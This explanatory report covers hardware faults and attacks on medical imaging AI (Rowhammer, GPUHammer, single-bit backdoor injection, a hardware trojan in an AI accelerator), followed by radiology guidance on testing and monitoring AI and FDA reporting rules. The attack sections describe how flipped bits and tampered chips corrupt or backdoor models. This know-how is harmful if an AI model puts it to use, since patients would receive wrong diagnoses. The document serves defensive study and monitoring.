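Mirsky and colleagues describe a patient who adds a spinal fracture to their own scan to claim insurance money, which requires no attack on the model. They also suggest that a criminal could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. A manufacturer has more reason than a clinic to worry about poisoning, because one corrupted model could reach every customer. The clinic's cheapest protection against forged scans is to encrypt its image traffic, which also makes it harder for intruders to steal patient data.

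## Experiments with hardware faults and tampered chips

A hospital can confirm that its copy of a model matches the manufacturer's release bit for bit and still get wrong results. When the software starts, the server copies the model's weights, the millions of learned numbers that determine its output, from the disk into working memory. A graphics card (GPU) or similar chip then fetches the weights in batches and multiplies them by values from the scan. An error in the memory or the chip can change the result without changing the file on the disk.

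Some of these errors are accidents. Radiation or a worn-out memory cell may change a stored bit, or a processor may compute wrongly. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor core that gave 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156. Google engineers reported the same year finding a few cores that compute wrongly in every several thousand machines. The computer reports no error in these cases, so the wrong number passes into the next calculation.

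An attacker can also cause bits to flip. The best-known method, Rowhammer, uses a program that reads parts of memory so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring cells. The program can corrupt another user's data this way without permission to write to it. Someone who helps design or make a chip can also add a hidden malicious circuit, called a hardware trojan.

### What one flipped bit does

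Developers often store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value is

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127).

A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes it to 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

The effect on a patient depends on which bit flips. Suppose a model's last step multiplies this weight by one feature of the scan, adds 0.3 from the other features, and converts the total *t* into a score of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). The feature is 1 in this scan, and the software reports a finding if the score is above 0.5.

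| Bit that flips | New weight | Total | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.69 | Finding reported |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 0.80000006 | 0.69 | Finding reported |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.3 | 0.57 | Finding reported |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.45 | Finding missed |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.00 | Finding reported, as on almost any scan with this feature |

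Flipping the top exponent bit would cause a flood of alerts with identical scores, which radiologists would soon notice. If the oversized weight counted against disease, however, the alerts would stop, and radiologists could mistake the failure for a shift with few urgent cases. The sign flip is harder to notice because 0.45 is an ordinary score. Real models combine thousands of weights, so a small change to one usually alters the answer only for scans already close to the threshold.

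Some flips produce a value that is not a number. A weight between 1 and 2 has a stored exponent of 127 (01111111). Flipping its top bit gives 11111111, a pattern reserved for infinity and for a special value called "not a number", which then spreads through later calculations. A well-written program stops with an error, but a careless one would report no finding, because any test of whether "not a number" exceeds a threshold is false.

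Developers also shrink models by storing weights as 8-bit integers and multiplying them by a scale factor. In the usual format, the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it in the number 3 (00000011) gives 3 − 128 = −125. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to −1.25. Every weight stays between −1.28 and 1.27, which limits the damage but also means that a check for impossible values would not catch the error.

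### The 2019 bit-flip study

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped individual bits in 19 models that classify handwritten digits or photographs. In most of the models, 40% to 50% of the weights had at least one bit that, when flipped, cut the model's accuracy by more than 10%. Every model had at least one weight in which a single flip cut accuracy by over 90%.

Among the bit flips examined in five models, only those from 0 to 1 did severe damage. Most weights lie between −1 and 1, so changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can shrink a weight by at most about one, whereas changing it from 0 to 1 can make the weight extremely large.

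Storing the weights as 8-bit integers removed the problem in a small digit-reading model, where none of the 62,600 weights was vulnerable. This protection is weaker against an attacker who can choose several bits to flip. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack on a larger model with low-precision weights, in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

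For accidental faults, the chance that a random bit flip does serious harm matters more. In ResNet-50, a widely used image model, about 48% of the weights were vulnerable to a flip of the top exponent bit, the only one of each weight's 32 bits that the study tested. A random flip in the model's weights therefore has at least a 0.48 / 32, or 1.5%, chance of severe damage.

Hong and colleagues also cite a seemingly far more reassuring experiment, in which random errors in 2,600 of a model's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. If each random bit flip had a 1.5% chance of doing damage, 2,600 flips would include nearly 40 damaging ones, so that experiment probably used less severe errors or a number format less sensitive to them. A manufacturer would need to test its own model in the number format used in its product.

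The study then simulated Rowhammer attacks on a photograph classifier, using records of how 12 real sets of memory chips behave. The simulated attacker ran a program on the same cloud machine as the victim but could not choose which bits flipped. On average, the attack damaged the model in 15.6 of the 25 runs per set, ranging from 24 runs on the most vulnerable set to one on a more resistant set. The victim's program crashed in only 6 of the 300 runs, so waiting for a crash is a poor way to detect memory faults.

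In one study, some single-bit flips made a model misclassify one chosen image while reducing its overall accuracy by less than 5%. An accuracy test on a few hundred scans could easily miss such a change. The study did not test medical images.

### Bit flips in graphics-card memory

Most large models run on GPUs, whose memory differs from a computer's main memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory. The attack produced only eight bit flips across the four sections of memory it targeted, but one flip was enough to ruin a model.

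They tested five photograph classifiers with weights stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a format in which flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. When a flip hit that bit, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to below 0.1%. Flips in the fraction bits lowered no model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points. None of the eight flips could hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, although the team expected that a longer search would find one that could.

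The attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. This can happen in a cloud service that lets customers take turns on one card, but not where each customer has a whole card or a separate part of a card's memory. The team found no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, though a different attack might work on them.

The attack also required error-correcting memory (ECC) to be off, which is the default on the A6000. ECC stores extra check bits with each block of data. The standard version corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three or more can go undetected or cause a false correction. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%, and it takes up 6.5% of the card's memory. In July 2025, NVIDIA urged its customers to turn ECC on (The Hacker News, 2025).

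Turning on ECC prevented the earlier attacks, but it no longer stops every attack. In August 2026, OSG, a US research-computing consortium, passed on new NVIDIA guidance about GPUThor, an attack that flips several bits at once and overwhelms ECC (OSG, 2026).

ECC remains very effective against stray accidental flips. A typical block has 64 data bits and 8 check bits. If each bit flips independently with a small probability *p*, then

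chance of one flip ≈ 72p, and chance of two flips ≈ (72 × 71 / 2) × p² = 2,556p².

If *p* is one in a billion, single-bit flips are about 28 million times as common as double flips. The ratio is smaller in practice because a failing memory chip can corrupt many neighbouring bits. ECC also does not protect against a processor that reads the right numbers but multiplies them incorrectly.

### Attacks on medical models and small devices

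Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Hammering the Diagnosis*, attacked vision transformers used for medical imaging. These models divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The attack combines a backdoor in the model with bit flips in memory, and it succeeded 82.5% of the time on one model and 92.6% on another. These rates apply to an attacker who can already plant the backdoor and flip the bits, and they do not measure how likely a hospital is to face one.

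Earlier attempts to plant a backdoor through memory faults alone needed several bits to flip at the same time, which is very difficult in practice. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) reports a method that needs only one bit flip. Unlike in the poisoning experiments, the attacker does not have to tamper with the training data, but must still reach the memory in which the model is running.

Portable equipment faces a different risk because an attacker may be able to get close to it. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses and brief voltage changes to disturb a small processor while it classified digits and photographs. They had trained the model to give a chosen wrong answer when the resulting error occurred. The input image contained no trigger, so inspecting it would not have revealed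 the attack.

The same kind of attack might work on a handheld ultrasound device that runs a model on a similar chip, but the researchers did not test one. An attacker would need time with the device and repeated attempts. A real attacker would also probably lack the signals that the researchers added to the program to mark the right moment for a pulse.

### A backdoor inside a commercial accelerator

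In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a backdoor in the hardware itself. They altered a design from the US company Xilinx for a commercial AI accelerator, a circuit specialised for running models. The hidden addition made the circuit only 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

An accelerator's manufacturer usually doesn't know which models customers will run on it, so the hidden circuit does nothing at first. The attacker later obtains the target model, works out which weights to change, and loads the replacements into the circuit. The circuit then swaps in those weights whenever the target model runs on the chip, without changing other models.

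In the demonstration, the model recognised traffic signs. Swapping 30 weights, or 0.069% of the total, made it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when a trigger pattern appeared in the image. These figures imply a model of about 43,000 weights, compared with 25.6 million in ResNet-50. The trigger covered 6.25% of the image. A square trigger covering the same share of a 512 by 512 pixel CT image would be 128 pixels wide, and a radiologist who opened the scan would see it.

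The experiment used no medical images, but the method would defeat many of the checks a hospital might rely on. A cryptographic check of the model file would pass because the file is correct. An SBOM would not list the hidden circuit, and ordinary test images would not contain the trigger.

The attacker needs access to the chip during its design or manufacture, and later to the installed device. Warnecke and colleagues think a state or a multinational corporation could manage this. Different people could also carry out the two steps without knowing the details of each other's part.

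### Checking the weights and the output

ECC protects individual blocks of memory. A manufacturer can also check the whole model by comparing a hash of its weights with a hash of the original weights. Checking the file when the program starts cannot detect a bit that flips in memory later.

The software therefore has to recalculate the hash from the weights in the GPU's memory. If it does this every hour and the hospital processes 40 scans an hour, a flip could affect up to about 40 scans before the check finds it, and the hospital would know which ones to analyse again. The check would still miss wrong calculations and weights that a trojan swaps inside the chip.

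Known-answer test images cover some of those gaps. The software analyses stored scans at regular intervals and compares its output with the results the manufacturer recorded. If a fault changes the result on a share *q* of scans, the chance that *n* test images reveal it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 1% of scans, testing 300 images gives a 95% chance of detecting it. Comparing exact scores instead of yes-or-no results would catch more faults, since a damaged weight may shift many scores slightly without changing the result. The comparison needs a small tolerance because scores can differ slightly between normal runs on a GPU. The test may still miss a processor that fails only when hot, and it will miss a trojan if none of the images contain its trigger.

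Running every scan on two chips can expose calculation errors but doubles the computing required. It can also expose a hardware trojan if the second chip has a different design and manufacturer, since two copies of the same tampered chip would produce the same output.

### Built-in performance monitors

Rahaman and colleagues propose adding small monitoring circuits to the chip that runs the model. As the model processes an image, the circuits record statistics for each layer, such as how many values are close to zero and how widely the values spread. A small detector compares these statistics with a profile of the undamaged model and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

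The team tested the detector on models for photographs and text, with no medical images.

| Fault | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One random flip | 91.3% | 4.2% |
| Eight random flips | 97.4% | 2.9% |
| Exponent bits | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Sign bit | 90–93% | 5% |
| Fraction bits | 70–75% | 10–15% |

The detector is weakest on fraction bits, which is sensible because flips there do the least damage. Even the lower false-alarm rates would burden a hospital, though. If the 4.2% rate applied to each scan, a hospital with 1,000 scans a day would get 42 false alarms daily. The software could respond to an alarm by reloading the weights and analysing the scan again, which would take much less work than having a radiologist investigate.

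The monitors would increase processing time by about 10%, chip area by less than 4% and energy use by less than 3%. With a smaller set of 20 measurements, the increase in processing time falls to 6.3% and the detection rate is 93.6%. However, the team measured detection with a larger detector running in software on a GPU, and estimated the overheads from a design for a much smaller one on the chip. One of the signals that contributed most to detection was the model's "loss", which normally requires the correct answer, and that is not available for a new patient's scan.

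The system can also repair damage by resetting suspicious weights to the average for their layer. This raised one photograph classifier's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4%, close to its original 69.8%. In another test, 100 sign flips cut a model's accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%, and the repair raised it only to 46.9%. Because the manufacturer has the original weights, a medical device should reload them instead of running on estimates.

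Rahaman and colleagues argue that ECC is inadequate because its overhead keeps rising as it corrects more bit flips, while the overhead of their monitors stays the same. GPUThor supports their concern about deliberate attacks. The monitors could work alongside ECC, which a hospital can turn on today if its card supports it. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware trojan could bypass the monitors.

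### How practical are the attacks?

| Experiment | Access the attacker needs | Images tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A program on the same cloud machine as the model | Digits and photographs |
| Lin and colleagues | A program on the same GPU, with ECC off | Photographs |
| Latibari and colleagues | A backdoor in the model and a way to flip bits in its memory | Medical images |
| Hommes and colleagues | A backdoor in the model and physical access to the device | Digits and photographs |
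| Warnecke and colleagues | The chip's design or manufacture, then the installed device | Traffic signs |

A hospital server that runs only approved software gives an attacker few chances to use Rowhammer. An intruder who could run programs on it would usually have easier options, such as changing the results directly or using ransomware. Warnecke and colleagues also cite research in which producing a single useful bit flip could take days. The risk is greater in a cloud service that lets strangers share a GPU, because an attacker can rent time on it.

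Manufacturers may overlook Rowhammer attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists Rowhammer among 11 major types of attack on AI, but notes that it is missing from MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of such attacks.

A single accidental bit flip is unlikely to harm patients. The weights of ResNet-50 take up about 102 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, or 0.2% of the memory on a 48-gigabyte card. Suppose, for illustration, that ECC is off and one bit flips somewhere on the card each year. The yearly chance that the flip hits a weight and does severe damage is about 0.002 × 0.015, or roughly 1 in 30,000. Across 1,000 hospitals with one card each, that would happen about once in 30 years. Restarting the software would clear the fault by reloading the weights from disk.

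A defective chip is a bigger concern because it can corrupt scan after scan, and restarting does not repair it. Google's figure works out at very roughly one faulty core per 1,000 machines. If hospital servers were similar, a manufacturer with 1,000 installations might have one customer with a faulty core. This estimate is loose because data-centre processors may fail at a different rate from the GPUs that run imaging AI.

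Known-answer images are worth running even where an attack seems unlikely, because they take little effort and can reveal a defective processor that passes every memory check. A clinic that uses a cloud product cannot inspect the hardware, but it can ask the manufacturer whether other customers share the GPU, whether ECC is on, and how often the software checks the weights in memory.

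## The radiologists' 2026 standard for testing and monitoring AI

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is guidance for hospitals and clinics on choosing, testing and monitoring imaging AI. The college wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), a professional body for people who work on radiology's computer systems. The college's Council approved it in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 October 2026.

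The guidance covers software that detects, diagnoses, triages or measures, as well as generative AI and models that hospitals build themselves. It excludes AI that helps a scanner acquire or reconstruct images, although a change to that software can affect every model that later analyses the images.

### The wording and its legal weight

Nearly every instruction in the version that went to the Council uses "should". For example, practices "should establish an AI governance group". One of the few firmer instructions is that staff training "is required" after each new software version or change of intended use. In what appears to be an earlier draft, the American College of Radiology only "encouraged" further training but wrote that computing staff "must" keep the system secure, where the Council's version uses "should".

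Neither word makes the instruction legally binding. The college says its practice parameters are educational tools and do not set a legal standard of care. In 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat one of the college's earlier standards as a national rule. But in a 2003 Arizona case, a concurring judge called such documents "useful in determining the duty owed" to a patient. If a hospital never tested its software and a patient was harmed, the patient's lawyers could therefore cite the practice parameter, though departing from it would not by itself prove negligence.

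### Governance, inventory and product selection

The governance group decides which products to use, how to test them and when to withdraw them. It should include at least one imaging physician and people from computing, administration and other relevant roles. A manufacturer should not take part in decisions about its own product, and a radiologist who requests a product should not vote on it. The minutes should record any risks the group accepts and the conditions for withdrawing the product. A small clinic may give one person several roles or share staff with a regional network.

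The group also needs an up-to-date inventory of the AI in use. Each entry should list the version, the deployment date, the intended patients, the rules that select scans for the model, and the results of the clinic's own tests. It should also list any predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that covers the product. Without the version number, a clinic cannot tell whether a fall in accuracy began with an update.

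The standard gives little advice on choosing a product. Practices should have defined clinical, technical and business criteria. If a clinic treats children but buys software for adults only, it should record its reasons and its plan for the patients the software excludes. The American College of Radiology also runs AI Central, a public catalogue of FDA-cleared products. The catalogue now has a calculator that predicts a product's errors from how common the disease is among a clinic's patients.

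### Acceptance testing

In an acceptance test, a clinic tests a product on local data before using it on patients. The college's definition also allows a trial with a few radiologists after the software goes live. The test scans should come from different makes and models of scanner and include some of poor quality and, where relevant, some taken at low radiation doses. The clinic should agree on pass marks before the test. The college does not suggest pass marks or a number of scans.

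In a December 2025 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology said that some institutions spread the test over three to six months. They first run the software outside the clinical system, on past scans with known answers. If it does well, a few radiologists use it on current patients, and then the rest do. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay* (2025) describes a similar sequence but also covers whether the product is worth its cost.

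Suppose a hospital tests a product on 100 scans with disease, 25 from each of four scanners, and the product detects disease in 90 of them. The exact 95% interval for sensitivity is about 82% to 95%. If the product detects disease in 23 of the 25 scans from one scanner, the interval for that scanner is 74% to 99%. A test of this size can show that a product fails completely with one scanner, but it could easily miss a drop in sensitivity of ten percentage points.

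The college told the FDA that a hospital should test again if it changes its scanning protocol, installs new equipment that feeds the model, or begins to see different patients, for instance after buying another hospital. New versions of the model also need a new assessment. The practice parameter does not mention tests for faulty or tampered hardware.

### Security, privacy and software outside FDA regulation

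Practices should encrypt scans in storage and in transit, which would have made the interception in Mirsky and colleagues' lung-scan experiment much harder. They should allow only approved networks, devices and users to access the data, and log the data the AI uses. If a hospital shares patient data with a manufacturer, it should remove identifying details where feasible or sign an agreement under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The college does not tell clinics to request a software bill of materials.

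Staff should also know how to work without the AI, and they should get a warning when it is down so that nobody mistakes a missing alert for a normal result.

For software outside FDA regulation, such as a hospital's own models and some generative AI, the college recommends extra oversight, which may include legal review, more money for monitoring, and approval from an institutional review board (the committee that protects people in research). This advice matters because no regulator has checked the evidence for such software, but a recommendation is a weak safeguard for the products with the least outside scrutiny.

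The college also recommends that only physicians who could do the same task unaided should use imaging AI. Read literally, this would rule out products such as IDx-DR, which primary care staff use because no eye specialist is present. The guidance is more permissive about triage software, which a practice may use for diagnosis if it makes an informed decision to go beyond the product's label, despite the FDA's 2022 warning about stroke products. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) is stricter and treats any use beyond the label as a new use that needs its own acceptance test. Cook chaired the committee that wrote the practice parameter.

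### The ARCH-AI badge

The American College of Radiology launched a recognition scheme called ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI) in 2024. The criteria in its *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* largely match the practice parameter. One criterion is firmer than the parameter and requires a product to pass a check by the site's cybersecurity or compliance team before deployment. The site must also register for Assess-AI, the college's monitoring registry.

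A site earns the badge by attesting that it meets the criteria. The criteria set no minimum accuracy and do not mention an inspection. Coombs and colleagues describe them as deliberately "not prescriptive", so that sites can adapt them. The badge therefore shows patients only that the hospital says it has a process for testing and monitoring AI, not that the process works or that the software is accurate. The college told the FDA that the practice parameter will be the basis for a future accreditation programme, which could be more demanding.

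### The Assess-AI registry

Assess-AI compares the software's results with radiologists' reports at many hospitals. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site sends the AI's result, the text of the radiologist's report, the patient's demographics and technical data about the scan, such as the scanner and protocol. The images stay at the hospital. A program there helps staff remove identifying details, though the date of the scan remains.

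A commercial language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found a brain bleed. The case is concordant if this answer matches the AI's result and discordant if it doesn't. For discordant cases, staff can identify the patient locally and look at the scan. The college calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that such models make mistakes. If the model misreads 1% of reports, about ten cases in every 1,000 will be wrongly classified. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) uses several language models together to assess a triage tool for brain bleeds.

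In May 2026 the American College of Radiology listed twelve uses that the registry supports, including software for brain bleeds, lung clots and collapsed lungs. The college plans to add report-drafting software. Sites pay $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, plus a one-time $500 registration fee if they are new to the college's registries.

Sites see their concordance rate next to the national rate and can compare themselves with hospitals of a similar type. The chart shows the site as a star and the national rate as a circle with its 95% confidence interval (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*). This interval can mislead a small hospital. If the national rate is 95% across 100,000 scans, the interval extends only about 0.14 percentage points either side. A hospital with 200 scans could easily differ from that rate by two points through chance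 alone, so it needs an interval around its own rate too.

The agreement rate also depends on how common the disease is. Software with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would agree with a perfect radiologist on 94.25% of scans at a hospital where 5% of scans showed disease, but on only 92% at a hospital where 20% did. The second hospital's rate would be lower even though the software's sensitivity and specificity were the same at both.

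### When the radiologist repeats the software's error

If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the registry records agreement. Suppose 100 scans show disease, the software detects 90, and radiologists report all 90 of those and raise no false alarms. The registry then records a disagreement for only those of the software's ten misses that the radiologists caught.

| Software misses that radiologists catch | Missed by both | Sensitivity measured against the reports |
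|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 91.8% |
| 4 | 6 | 95.7% |
| 0 | 10 | 100.0% |

The software appears to improve as radiologists rely on it more. The college told the FDA that experts should review cases where the radiologist and the software disagree, but that will not find the abnormalities both missed, because the two agree in those cases.

A study at two British hospital trusts shows that a rise in agreement is hard to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the output of commercial chest X-ray software in ten sessions over three months. The X-rays were old, so the decisions did not affect patients. At the first trust, agreement stayed level. At the second, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% per session, which raises a typical reader's agreement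 from roughly 70% to 83% after ten sessions.

The readers at the second trust were junior doctors who fitted the sessions around their clinical work, so they may have become less careful. They may instead have learned when to trust the software. Luis and colleagues could not tell which without a reference standard. Each reader's results stayed within the range expected by chance.

### Four ways to detect drift

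Brady and colleagues suggest that a hospital record the characteristics of its scans when it accepts a product, then watch for changes. This input check can reveal a new scanner or protocol before anyone knows whether accuracy has fallen. The check can also cover the images themselves. In the British study, a separate model turned each X-ray into a set of numbers, and a statistical test picked out the unusual ones. The test flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, and most of those 78 had real problems such as poor positioning. However, the threshold came from the same X-rays and was designed to flag a little under a tenth of them, so the count doesn't show whether quality was getting worse.

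A second method tracks how often the software reports a finding. Luis and colleagues used a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence from one scan to the next. To look for a doubling of the odds of a positive result, the chart adds

ln(2 / (1 + p)) for a positive result, and −ln(1 + p) for a negative one,

where *p* is the expected chance of a positive for a patient of that age and sex. If *p* is 10%, a positive adds about 0.60 and a negative subtracts about 0.10. In the usual design the total cannot fall below zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. The charts signalled a change for four findings across the two products. Some of these may be false alarms, because the team ran many charts without correcting for their number.

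The third method, checking agreement with radiologists' reports, comes closer to measuring accuracy but has the weakness described above. The fourth is an audit, in which experts review a random sample of scans without seeing the software's result. The sample has to include scans on which the software and the report agree. Audits matter most for software that files reports without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that incident reports are unlikely to be an adequate substitute because users report too few device problems.

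The monitoring system in the British study deleted raw data after 30 days, so the input and output records from the second trust were gone by the time the team tried to extract them. A hospital that discovers a problem months later would want those records to establish when it began.

### How long a fall in sensitivity can go unnoticed

Suppose a hospital runs triage software on 100 scans a day, five of which show disease. Its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, while its specificity stays at 90%. The number of confirmed diseased cases needed to detect the fall is approximately

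n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

In a one-sided test, 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The hospital reaches 69 diseased cases in 14 days if experts check every scan, or in 138 days if they check a random tenth. The experts read about 1,380 scans either way, but during the slower audit the software misses 69 more diseased scans than it would have before the fall.

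The same comparison works for cheaper methods. The estimates for agreement assume that radiologists report every diseased scan the software flags, never report disease that is absent, and write reports that the language model reads correctly.

| What the hospital monitors | Approximate days to detect the fall |
|---|---|
| Expert check of every scan | 14 |
| Expert check of one scan in ten | 138 |
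| Agreement, if radiologists catch 8 in 10 of the software's misses | 17 |
| Agreement, if they catch 4 in 10 | 32 |
| Agreement, if they catch none | Never |
| Number of alerts a day | 295 |

Comparing the software's results with radiologists' reports is therefore a good way to detect this fall, as long as the radiologists read independently. Counting alerts is a poor way to detect it because the count drops only from 14 to 13.5 a day, far less than it normally varies from day to day. A sensible hospital would monitor agreement continuously and use a small audit to check how many misses the radiologists share with the software.

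The alarm threshold also involves a trade-off between false alarms and undetected falls in sensitivity. Among 69 diseased cases, the software would miss about 7 at the old sensitivity and 14 at the new one. An alarm set at 12 misses has a 4% chance of going off if sensitivity hasn't fallen and a 75% chance if it has. Setting it at 11 raises those chances to 8% and 84%. A hospital that repeats the 14-day test all year with the 12-miss threshold should expect about one false alarm.

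The practice parameter says each clinic should decide who can take an AI product offline and consider setting its own "stop rules", the conditions that trigger a product's withdrawal. Its only examples of stop rules are for imaging children. They include a significant fall in performance and repeated use on the wrong scans, and none has a numerical threshold.

### Failures found at the Mayo Clinic

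The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, uses 17 imaging algorithms of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes what the clinic learned from expanding its monitoring in 2024. Before then, it was often radiologists who reported missing results.

One algorithm outlines the arteries of the neck and brain on CT so that specialists can build three-dimensional models. During 2024 it increasingly failed to produce any output. Specialists had to draw the outlines by hand, and the median time to finish rose from 19 minutes to 44. They reported individual failures, but each looked different, and nobody could see the pattern.

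The annual review found the failures. Many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce larger images and thinner slices than the scanners used to develop the algorithm. The scanner type only partly explained the failures, because the software successfully processed some scans from these scanners. The team changed the selection rules to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and began developing a new model. The new rules also stopped the software from running for more than an hour on a large scan before failing, which was longer than a specialist needed to do the job by hand.

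Weekly run counts exposed two other failures. An algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain normally ran about 29 times a week, but its runs dropped to zero after someone renamed an MRI series and the selection rule no longer recognised it. A prostate algorithm stopped running after a change to the computer systems. The team repaired the first algorithm and retired the second because another model could do the same work.

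A weekly count of zero is easy to interpret when an algorithm normally runs 29 times a week. Three of Mayo's algorithms average only three or four runs a week, so they may have weeks with none by chance. The counts also cannot show whether an output is correct, and Cook and colleagues rely on people to find wrong outlines. These cases are therefore good evidence for simple technical checks, but little evidence of how quickly a hospital would notice a loss of accuracy.

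### What manufacturers must monitor and what clinics must do

US rules require manufacturers to respond to problems, but do not generally require them to measure accuracy after sale.

| Subject | The manufacturer's duty under US rules | What the clinic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and harm | Investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA | Notice the problem and tell the manufacturer; hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries |
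| Security flaws | Monitor and patch them, for products covered by section 524B | Install the patches |
| Updates | Test them under its quality system or PCCP | Record the version, retrain staff and test again |
| Accuracy in routine use | No general duty, though the FDA can require a study of some devices | Test locally and monitor, as professional guidance |

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some manufacturers may have plans they have not published. Even a manufacturer willing to monitor its tool struggles to measure accuracy, because it rarely sees the radiologist's final report or the biopsy result.

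Clinics have the radiologists' reports they need to check AI results, but often lack the time to compare the two. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. The most common monitoring method was to compare past AI results with reports by hand. Some interviewees said that manufacturers could not meaningfully monitor their own products, and others wanted payment for collecting data for manufacturers. In an earlier survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

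The college wants the FDA to count a product's participation in a registry such as Assess-AI towards the manufacturer's surveillance commitments, which would give manufacturers a reason to help pay for monitoring. The college has a financial interest in this proposal. A registry that relies on reports would also need regular audits before its data could serve as evidence of accuracy.

### British and European guidance

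Britain's Royal College of Radiologists also assigns much of the work to the hospital. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* defines monitoring as a continuing process carried out by the institution using the software, at a frequency that suits the product and its use. The college keeps a voluntary register of where British hospitals use AI, but as of 2025 the register did not collect performance data, so it could not serve the same purpose as Assess-AI.

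The joint statement by Brady and colleagues, which the European Society of Radiology co-wrote, calls continuous monitoring preferable and recommends re-evaluating each product at least once a year. The American practice parameter calls for continuous monitoring with "periodic reports" but sets no interval.

The larger difference is that Article 26 of the EU AI Act is due to make monitoring a legal duty from August 2028 for clinics that use high-risk imaging AI, while US federal law has no general equivalent. An American clinic that never checks its software's accuracy would therefore usually break no rule until a patient was harmed.

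## What recalls and adverse-event reports show

When someone notices a failure, US rules may require a report to the FDA. The agency receives more than two million medical device reports a year and publishes them in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. It keeps a separate database of recalls. Researchers have searched both databases for failures of AI devices. The records are useful for identifying what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen.

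### Who must report a failure

The deadlines below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. They run from the day the company or facility learns of the event.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
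| Hospital or outpatient facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or outpatient facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Importers have duties similar to those of manufacturers, but they report malfunctions only to the manufacturer. The EU allows less time to report, generally 15 days for a serious incident.

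Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. If triage software stops sending alerts and nobody appears to have been harmed, the hospital can restart it without reporting the failure. The manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction, but only if it learns of it. Physicians' offices are exempt from the reporting requirements, so a doctor who uses AI to screen patients for eye disease in a private office need not report even an injury. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

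The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that adverse-event reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it, so a report does not prove that the device was at fault.

### How a recall works

An adverse-event report describes an event, while a recall is a company's action to fix or withdraw a product that breaks the law. Either can happen without the other. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a recall may involve removing the product or correcting it where it is. For software, the correction may be an update, and hospitals can sometimes keep using the product in the meantime. The FDA's 2022 letter about stroke triage software was a warning to users, not a recall.

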